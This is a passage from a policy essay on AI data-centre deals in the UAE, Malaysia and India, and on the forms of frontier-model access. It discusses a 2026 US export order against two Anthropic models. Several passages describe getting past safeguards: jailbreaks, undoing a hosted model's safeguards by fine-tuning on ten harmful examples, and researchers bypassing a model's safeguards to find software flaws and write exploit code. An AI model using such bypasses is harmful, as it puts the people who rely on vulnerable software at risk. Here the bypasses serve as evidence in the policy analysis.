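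Fortune (2025) described a draft deal under which the UAE could import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. The first licences excluded G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. In November 2025 Washington approved chips for G42 equivalent to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, on condition that the company met security and reporting requirements, as Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reported. At CSIS's conversion rate, that equals about 135,000 H100s, or 2.7 times what the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have allowed the whole UAE without special permission.

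In return for this access, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China, and the White House says the UAE will fund data centres in the United States at least as large as those it builds at home, according to Fast Company Middle East. Organisations that receive the chips must accept regular audits, outside checks and supervision by both governments, according to *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*.

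In July 2026 the United States let Emirati government agencies, G42, its cloud business Core42 and eight American companies receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. The American companies' approvals have no expiry date, but those for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). To keep them, the two companies must become American companies by then or apply again. In September G42 was in early talks about taking an American majority shareholder or creating a new company in the United States, according to Eastmoney's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026).

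The United States is pressing an Emirati firm to accept foreign control in return for a dependable supply of chips, which is nearly the reverse of China's car policy. The UAE could offer more money, land and energy than most hosts, but it had no other source of comparable chips.

*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that the campus's first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of capacity, were complete by December 2026. It is too early to tell whether the campus has raised local capability. The UAE's earlier record in AI owes little to it. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, then one of the strongest open-weight models, in 2023, after training it on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon. The institute had recruited researchers, partly from abroad, and given them a budget for compute, which did not require the country to host a giant data centre.

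Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and officials are now likely to spread the later phases of the campus across several sites, some perhaps underground, according to Reuters.

### Johor

Malaysia requires much less of foreign companies. Those with Malaysia Digital status may be wholly foreign-owned and can hire foreign specialists freely. A committee that Johor set up in 2024 to vet data centres turned down nearly 30 per cent of applications in its first five months, but its main concern was the strain on water and power. No general rule reserves compute for Malaysian users. Foreign companies have promised training instead. Microsoft, for example, pledged in 2024 to train 200,000 Malaysians in AI as part of a $2.2 billion investment. The number of people trained is weak evidence that any of them can run a data centre or train a model.

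There are signs of linkages in construction. Sunway Construction, a Malaysian company, won a contract worth about 1.7 billion ringgit in 2022 to build a data centre in Johor. Its gains would matter more if it went on to win similar work abroad, as Costa Rican suppliers found new customers after supplying their first multinational. Some Malaysian companies also own data-centre capacity. The conglomerate YTL, which is building AI data centres in Johor with Nvidia's technology, launched its own Malay language model in 2025. YTL had a reason to try producing models because it owned chips, unlike the landlord of a building leased to ByteDance.

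Malaysia's best-known statistic, the share of approved investment that goes to data centres and cloud computing, is a poor measure of gains in local capability. Approvals include spending on imported chips and on projects that may never open. They also do not measure how many Malaysian engineers have moved from a foreign data centre to a local firm.

### India

India combines foreign data centres with a separate programme that pays for local users' compute. Google announced in October 2025 that it would spend $15 billion over five years on a gigawatt-scale site in Visakhapatnam, Andhra Pradesh. Its Indian partners, AdaniConneX and Airtel, are to supply data-centre infrastructure and network connections, but this gives local firms no role in Google's models. The state government forecast about 188,000 direct and indirect jobs. That is hard to believe, even though a dollar pays for more workers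 in India, because Virginia's auditors credited their state's entire data-centre industry with 74,000.

India's February 2026 budget added a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud companies that serve customers worldwide from Indian data centres. These companies must sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller. A reseller learns to market and support a cloud service, which falls short of learning to build one.

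India's compute programme has achieved more. The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in 2024. Under it, private companies, most of them Indian, rent out more than 38,000 AI chips at subsidised prices of around 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. The government chose the start-up Sarvam to build an Indian model and allotted it 4,096 Nvidia H100s. In May 2025 Sarvam released a model made by further training one from the French company Mistral. In February 2026, less than a year later, it released two that it had trained from scratch, the larger with 105 billion parameters.

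Sarvam's founders had already spent years on Indian-language AI, so the chips alone don't explain its progress. But the comparison with Google's site is useful because India bought access to compute for people who could use it, and they built models without a foreign company having to teach them. Foreign suppliers are still involved, and not all of them are American. *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that the Emirati company G42 has agreed to deploy a supercomputer in India that runs on chips from the American company Cerebras.

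| | UAE campus | Johor | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local ownership | G42 builds, American firms operate | Optional | Indian partners in buildings and networks |
| Compute for local users | About a fifth of chips planned for G42 | No general reservation | Subsidised rental under a separate programme |
| Training | A planned science park and an existing AI university | Company pledges | Support for local model developers |
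| Local suppliers | No published quota | No general quota; Malaysian builders win contracts | Reseller rule |
| Result so far | 200 megawatts built | Large approvals, some local builders and one local model | Models trained from scratch |

### China's cloud licensees

China's cloud licensing rules are the closest precedent for a transfer requirement in computing. Foreign companies can't normally get the licences they need to sell cloud services there, so a Chinese company has to hold the licence, run the service and sign the contracts with customers. The foreign company supplies the technology and the brand for a fee. Microsoft's cloud has operated this way since 2014 through 21Vianet, a data-centre company. Amazon uses two partners, Sinnet in Beijing and NWCD in Ningxia. In 2017 it sold Sinnet the physical equipment for the Beijing service for up to 2 billion yuan.

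21Vianet and Sinnet took on far more of the operation than a reseller would. Their staff run the data centres, deal with faults and support customers, so they must have learned how to operate a modern cloud. There is little sign that they learned to build one, and neither became a leading cloud developer. China's market leaders are Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, none of which was licensed by Amazon or Microsoft. Alibaba started its cloud business in 2009 and wrote its own core software.

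Nobody seems to have measured the partners' learning in the way Bai and colleagues did for cars, so a smaller gain may have gone unnoticed. China more likely benefited from protection. The rules slowed the expansion of foreign clouds and made them less attractive, which left room for Alibaba and other Chinese companies that already had the engineers to compete. China began to relax the rules in 2024, when its own companies were already well established, by opening a trial of wholly foreign-owned data centres in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hainan.

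A licensee in a country that hosts foreign-built AI data centres may learn only to run the machines. Few governments could get even that, because most have neither China's market nor a domestic company like Alibaba to benefit from the protection.

### Enclaves or ports?

Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) argues that foreign technology once gave developing countries a chance to build expertise and start local firms, but that AI suppliers now offer only "leased access to AI platforms". American policy advice partly supports this view. Egan's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) advises Washington to keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies while supplying partners with less powerful computing. It also recommends helping partners with applications so that they have less reason to want their own frontier compute.

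The counterargument is that a host should judge a data centre by its benefits to users, not by what its staff learn. A port employs few people for its cost, and most of its cranes may be foreign, but every exporter in the country can use it. Power stations are similar. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, wants the UAE to sell AI services abroad, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says Stargate UAE could connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced models. There is good evidence that digital infrastructure can bring such benefits. A 2019 study by Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen found that employment rose in African areas that gained fast internet when undersea cables arrived.

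One weakness of the comparison is that exporters need a port nearby, while AI users may not need a nearby data centre. The Commerce Department says the campus will offer quick responses to the nearly half of humanity living within 3,200 kilometres. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip to a user 3,200 kilometres away takes roughly 32 milliseconds. A user twice as far away would wait 64 milliseconds, but few would notice the difference because a chatbot often takes seconds to write its reply. The UAE already had the world's highest rate of AI use in early 2026, before the campus opened.

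Countries can get most of the benefits of using AI without hosting data centres. Hosting brings further benefits when the law requires sensitive records to stay in the country, or when compute is so scarce that users without a reserved share cannot get enough. The second reason is likely to matter more as more companies use AI agents, but it applies only if the host country has reserved a share.

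The same data centre can be an enclave for its suppliers and staff and a port for its users. But the port comparison leaves out how few countries have the hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of public cloud regions, the groups of data centres from which providers serve customers. In that count, only 30 countries had regions with the graphics chips used for AI. China and the United States together had 49 of these regions, and the rest of the world had 52.

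### What evidence would settle it

No published study has followed local firms or workers before and after an AI data centre opened in a developing country and compared them with similar ones elsewhere. Most figures come from governments and companies announcing projects. Virginia's audit is careful, but it covers a rich state with a long-established data centre industry. It found that most of the economic benefit came during construction.

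Economists could get better evidence by comparing towns that won a data centre with the runners-up. Michael Greenstone, Richard Hornbeck and Enrico Moretti made this comparison for large American factories, and reported in 2010 that five years after a county won a factory, its existing factories were 12 per cent more productive than those in counties that had narrowly lost. Tax records like Costa Rica's would show whether suppliers grew and found other customers, and employment records would show where technicians went when they left.

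The most useful data for AI would be how many chip-hours local universities and firms used, and what they used them for. Operators already record usage to bill customers, so a government could make reporting it a condition of tax breaks. The enclave description would be right if local users' share stayed near zero and former staff rarely joined local firms, but wrong if local firms used the site to train or adapt models that they couldn't have made with rented compute abroad.

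### What a host should ask for

Reserving a share of compute for local users looks like the best bargain. One per cent of G42's 35,000 approved chips would be 350 chips, or about 1,350 H100 equivalents. That is nearly as much as SK Telecom's consortium used to train A.X K1, so an Emirati university could in principle repeat that run in about 12 weeks. Based on Stargate UAE's budget and the analyst Lennart Heim's assumption of 2 kilowatts per chip for the campus, 350 chips would cost about $21 million, less than a thousandth of that budget. The clause reserving the compute needs to fix a price and name a group of local users, because G42's own share doesn't guarantee local use. According to Semafor, G42 expects its customers to include hyperscalers and developers of AI agents as well as energy and health-care users.

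The other terms follow from the older cases.

| Term | Reason to ask | Chance of getting it |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved compute for local users | Lets capable people move from use to production | Good, if the host asks early |
| Local staff in operating jobs, with tests of what they can do | China's railway ministry paid only for technology its engineers had mastered | Fair, if tax breaks depend on it |
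| Help for local suppliers to meet the buyer's standards | Costa Rican suppliers improved after winning contracts | Fair |
| Shared ownership | Brings income and some information, but not necessarily skill | Good for hosts with capital |
| A guaranteed supply of future chips | Protects the host when today's chips are out of date | Poor, since Washington decides |
| A free choice of customers | Lets the host use spare capacity as it likes | Poor, for the same reason |
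| Closed model weights and training methods | Would transfer the most knowledge | Very poor |

A quota for locally made cables or transformers could breach World Trade Organization rules, which restrict requirements to buy local goods. Training local suppliers and introducing them to the operator raises fewer problems and may work better, since a supplier that wins a contract on merit is more likely to find other customers.

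The timing of negotiations matters more for data centres than it did for mines and oilfields. The economist Raymond Vernon observed in 1971 that a host country can demand better terms once a foreign company has invested in a mine, because the company can't take the mine away. A data centre's buildings can't be moved either, but its chips lose most of their value within a few years, and the host needs the supplier's cooperation to replace them. G42 is already in this position, with a campus under construction and an approval that expires in April 2027. A host is probably in its strongest position before it signs, when developers short of power at home want its electricity and no neighbouring country has yet offered a similar site on easier terms.

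## What does access to a frontier model transfer?

Developers rarely give a host country the weights of their best closed models, but they offer several more limited forms of access. In general, the more the recipient learns from a form of access, the less of it the supplier can take back and the harder it is to prevent misuse.

### Six forms of access

The entries in the table are broad judgements.

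| Form of access | Level of capability | What the supplier can withdraw | Misuse risk it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted use | Use | Everything, at once | Low, since the developer can watch and block |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Use, with practice in preparing data | Everything, including the tuned copy | Tuning can weaken safeguards |
| Licensed copy run in the host country | Use and part of operation | Updates, support and the licence | The developer sees less, and thieves have another target |
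| Weights shared with a trusted partner | Operation and some production | Later versions and the legal right to use this one | One leak releases the model to everyone |
| Joint development | Production, perhaps innovation | Future cooperation | More people can build further models |
| Open weights | Operation and some production, for anyone with the chips | Only versions not yet released | Anyone can remove the safeguards |

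A hospital that uses a hosted model learns what to ask it and which answers to check. The developer can reduce or end access. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic tightened peak-hour limits for paying users because it was short of computing capacity. The developer can also see requests and refuse dangerous ones. Its main worries are distillation, which is using a model's outputs to train another model, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards.

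Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model. A tax office might send 5,000 letters with the correct replies, and the developer would train a copy of the model on them. The office's staff learn to choose examples and test the results, but the tuned copy stays on the developer's servers. Fine-tuning can also undo safeguards. Gomes cites a 2024 study in which researchers did this to one of OpenAI's hosted models with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents.

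A developer can instead install a model in the host country. Google, for example, sells a version of its Gemini models that runs in a customer's own data centre with no internet connection. Local staff run the machines, but the weights are locked, so they can't study or alter the model. The supplier can't switch off an isolated machine from abroad, but it can stop sending updates, which matters when models become outdated within months. It can't see what users ask, and it has to trust the site's security. The research organisation RAND defines five security levels, and a company at the third could probably stop criminal gangs or its own staff from stealing weights. Belfield (2024) reported in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no AI company then met that level.

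A partner that receives the weights can do much more. Microsoft has the right to use OpenAI's models and sells them through its own cloud. The danger is that one careless partner is enough to release a model to the world. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers it approved, and within about a week someone had posted them online. If each of n partners has a chance p of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak is

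1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each partner independently has a 2 per cent chance of leaking the model's weights, the chance of at least one leak is 33 per cent with 20 partners and 98 per cent with 200. This helps to explain why programmes with hundreds of partners give them hosted access.

Joint development transfers the most, because engineers who work on the same training run pass on tacit knowledge that nobody can take back. G42, Cerebras and a university in Abu Dhabi jointly trained Jais, an Arabic and English model, in 2023, but it was far from the frontier. Leading developers have little reason to let outsiders into their best training runs, just as carmakers have little reason to teach competitors.

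Open weights give anyone the same model that a trusted partner would get, but usually without help from the developer. Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and training software (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*).

### The order of June 2026

The risk of depending on hosted access became much clearer in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations that defend important software.

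On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to deny all foreign nationals access to both models. The order covered people inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees, probably because American export law treats sharing a controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone and kept its other models running.

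The government cited national security but, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), the administration feared that hostile users could do the same.

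Anthropic disputed that this was dangerous. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. These are the company's own tests, and it had reason to want the order lifted, but others can easily check the claim about Kimi because anyone can download the model. If that claim is right, attackers could already get elsewhere what the order withheld, at least for the flaws in Amazon's report.

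The government may have had other motives. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove also cites a report that Anthropic had resisted a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily. According to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), it is plausible that officials wanted to stop the release for Americans too and used export controls because they were available.

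On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had committed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

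Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, which made the model slightly less useful for users everywhere.

### How other countries reacted

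Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Some European lawmakers said Washington had a "kill switch". *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026), a Korean report, describes American allies as agitated and calling for technology of their own.

Other developers saw a chance to win customers. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders. The Japanese company Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls" from its model. Graylin and Rosenwasser present these releases as responses to the order. The advertising may have been a response, but Z.ai can't have trained a model in a day, so it was going to release one anyway.

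Europe lost little in the short run. AI Frontiers notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it considers comparable to Fable 5, stayed available, and that European governments had not yet built American models deeply into their administration. The order was also unlikely to last. By one count that Graylin and Rosenwasser cite, more than two-thirds of the leading AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad, so a lasting ban would have kept many of Anthropic's engineers from using their own product.

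The larger effect is on expectations. In the earlier hedging example, paying for an alternative was worthwhile once the yearly chance of a cut-off passed 4 per cent. Before June 2026, a government could reasonably have estimated a lower chance of losing access to a hosted American model. That estimate would be harder to justify now, particularly since OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners that month at the US government's request. It is unclear, though, how many customers abroad have switched.

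### Is it like a foreign owner leaving?

Customers of Fable 5 lost a continuing service from abroad, as Indonesian factories did when they lost their foreign owners, but the comparison fails in two ways.

The factories kept their buildings, machines and workers, and could keep operating at a lower level. A customer that loses access to a hosted model keeps only the answers it has already received and what its staff have learned about using the model. If there were no other models, the customer would lose the capability entirely.

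But there are other models, and changing to one is much easier than finding a new foreign parent. The loss from a cut-off is roughly

d × v × (1 − s) + c

Here d is the number of days, v is the model's daily value to the customer, s is the share of that value a substitute provides, and c is the cost of switching. For example, a translation office that gets 1,000 dollars a day of value from a model would have lost 19,000 dollars over the 19 days until Fable 5 returned if it had no substitute. With a substitute that provided 95 per cent of the value and cost 2,000 dollars to set up, it would have lost 2,950 dollars. A security team that needed abilities only Mythos 5 had would have been much closer to the case without a substitute.

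The cause was different too. A factory owner usually leaves because another location is more profitable, so a host can try to keep the factory with tax breaks or better suppliers. Anthropic wanted to keep its foreign customers, and no offer to the company could have prevented the order.

### Who builds on open weights?

Many governments and firms can already use open models instead of hosted ones. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, had more than two million public models by 2025. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese developers accounted for 17 per cent of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers. The OpenRouter figures above are more recent and show a much larger Chinese share, but neither source covers most companies that run models on their own machines.

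National projects use open weights in different ways.

| Place | Model | What it is built on |
|---|---|---|
| Rio de Janeiro | The city's own model (2026) | Qwen, from Alibaba |
| Singapore | SEA-LION | Small models trained from scratch in 2023, then American open models and Qwen |
| United Arab Emirates | K2 Think | Qwen in 2025, then a local base model in 2026 |
| India | Sarvam's models | A French model in 2025, then models trained from scratch in 2026 |
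| South Korea | A.X K1 | Trained from scratch |

People who build on Qwen depend on Alibaba, or another publisher, only for the next version. But they inherit Qwen's faults and biases, and Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a popular base model can spread to everything built on it. A developer can fix a hosted model for all its users at once, but users of open weights have to install fixes themselves.

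### What does adapting a model teach?

Adapting a model takes far less computing than training one. The number of calculations for training is roughly

6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the pieces of words that the model learns from. The first K2 Think started from a version of Qwen with 32 billion parameters, which Alibaba had trained on up to 18 trillion tokens. The table assumes that each chip is an H100 running at a third of its top speed.

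| | Tokens | Calculations | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | About 120 days on 1,000 chips |
| Fine-tuning | 1 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | About 20 hours on 8 chips |

A small university team can adapt a model that it couldn't have trained. It learns to collect data in its own language, write tests, run the training software and serve the result to users, but not to filter trillions of tokens, choose the model's design or keep a thousand chips working for four months. The team is in a similar position to Hyundai's workers when they assembled Fords, though it has more freedom to alter the product.

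The national models don't show whether adapting foreign models leads to training one's own. Sarvam adapted foreign models before training its own, but its founders were already experienced. The Emirati university behind K2 Think had helped train a base model before it adapted Qwen. Singapore trained its own small models first and then switched to adapting larger foreign ones, presumably because they were better than anything it could afford to train.

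Singapore's choice seems sensible for a country that mainly wants good models for its region's languages. Its team has changed base models several times, and its language data and tests remain useful with each new one. A government that fears losing access to new open models also has to pay for some training from scratch, because people learn the skills involved only by doing it.

### Access for allies and defenders

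The most capable models can find flaws in software, which can help both the people who repair it and the people who attack it. Developers have responded by choosing who may use these models.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, an earlier model, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by June. The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet security requirements, and for most of them Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members included NATO and Samsung, according to 9to5Mac (2026). A few Indian organisations also joined.

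OpenAI began its own scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February. The company vets security companies and researchers before they can use a more permissive model, and since June it has let some of them build its models into products for their customers. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) lists partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and EU institutions.

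The US government is also involved in choosing who gets access. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days with a new model before they release it to trusted partners. They may also choose those partners together with the government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. An allied government therefore can't read the rules that may decide whether its power companies get a new model, whereas CoCom's members shared a list and had a vote on it.

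Allies also tend to wait longer for access. The EU got Mythos about two months after the first American organisations did. When the government partly lifted the June order, American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for foreign partners. Those partners presumably kept Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover.

Selective access lets recipients use a frontier model but teaches them little about how to build one. Unlike most hosted use, it has a lasting benefit, because security flaws repaired during access stay repaired after it ends. Anthropic says the slowest step is now checking and repairing flaws, so an ally may gain as much from more security engineers as from earlier access.

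### Proposals for sharing development and benefits

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would promote research and access to AI in its member countries and check that they regulate frontier models properly. A second agreement would let countries import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules. A register of chips and random audits would help enforce it. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in a public-private partnership, which would start with a pilot project and gradually absorb competing projects.

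The first two proposals would offer most countries chips and the use of models. The joint project would let its members help produce models, since their engineers would share in the training. Belfield's bargain assumes that chips are scarce and necessary. That is sound for training at the frontier, but Belfield concedes that the case would weaken if better algorithms reduced the need for compute. A country could also accept the terms and then break them. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

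Middle powers could also cooperate without waiting for the United States. AI Frontiers suggests that European countries, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and India pool their purchases, as four European countries did to build the Eurofighter jet. It also notes that the United States depends on foreign chip companies, which gives countries such as the Netherlands and Japan more bargaining power than they would have as customers alone. But these countries would have to act together, and their chip companies earn a great deal from American buyers. AI Frontiers argues that Europe is unlikely to raise enough public money to catch up through subsidies, since Meta alone planned to invest 125 billion dollars in 2026 and still trailed the leaders.

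Gomes proposes making openness safer by controlling chips instead of models. Chips would carry hardware that could prove what they were being used for, and an international body would check their use. This could keep models widely available, but replacing the chips already in use would take years, and governments would have to agree on which uses to forbid.

### The case for restriction

A developer can't recall a model's weights after releasing them, or see who is using the model and for what. A determined user can train away its safeguards and pass the altered version on. If the model can find and exploit flaws in the software of banks or power grids, or help someone make a biological weapon, a single release could do harm that no later rule could undo.

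Gomes replies that closed models share the weakness, since ten examples also undid a hosted model's safeguards. That is true, but a developer that hosts a model can refuse the examples, watch for abuse and close the account. A stronger reply is that restrictions may lead people to use AI where nobody is monitoring it. In a 2025 survey of 302 security managers that Gomes cites, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Tse and colleagues add that the largest open models take a lot of compute and skill to run and alter, so the danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups. That is less reassuring when the feared attackers are states, which may have both.

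Restriction also fails if others offer the same thing. According to Cremean's *AI Export Controls* (2025), American law on emerging technologies requires officials to consider whether foreign countries are developing the technology, how a control would affect American development, and whether it would limit the technology's spread. Cremean concludes that most controls on AI software would do badly on these tests. A model well ahead of every open model could pass them for a while.

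How long a restriction is useful depends on how soon others catch up. Anthropic estimated in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. Keeping such a model from the public therefore gives defenders months of extra time, which helps only if they use it to repair their systems.

### The case for openness

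Supporters of openness argue that closed models leave other countries dependent, and the June order is their best example. Defenders of restriction can reply that countries using open weights are still dependent, because they need chips to run the models and a foreign company to publish better ones. This dependence is milder, since a country keeps the weights it already has. A cautious government could use hosted models for most work and keep a tested open model ready for services that must not stop.

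American companies could also lose revenue and influence over how people use AI if customers abroad see American models as unreliable and build on Chinese ones instead. The satellite makers' experience after 1999 makes this plausible. But Chinese open models were gaining users well before June 2026, largely because they are cheap and good, so keeping American models available would not by itself win those users back. American companies would have to publish competitive open models of their own.

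Openness also lets outside researchers look for bias, test the developer's claims and study how a model works internally, which they usually can't do through a hosted service. A developer can meet part of this need by giving selected outsiders deeper access. American and British government testers and several private organisations examined Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before its release. But they missed the bypass that led to the order, which Amazon's researchers found. This suggests that a wider group would find things that selected testers miss. For models well behind the frontier, the benefits of openness probably outweigh the added danger, because an attacker can already get something as good. For the few models that can do what no open model can, holding back the weights while defenders prepare is safer, provided that allied defenders get access early and know the rules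 for keeping it.
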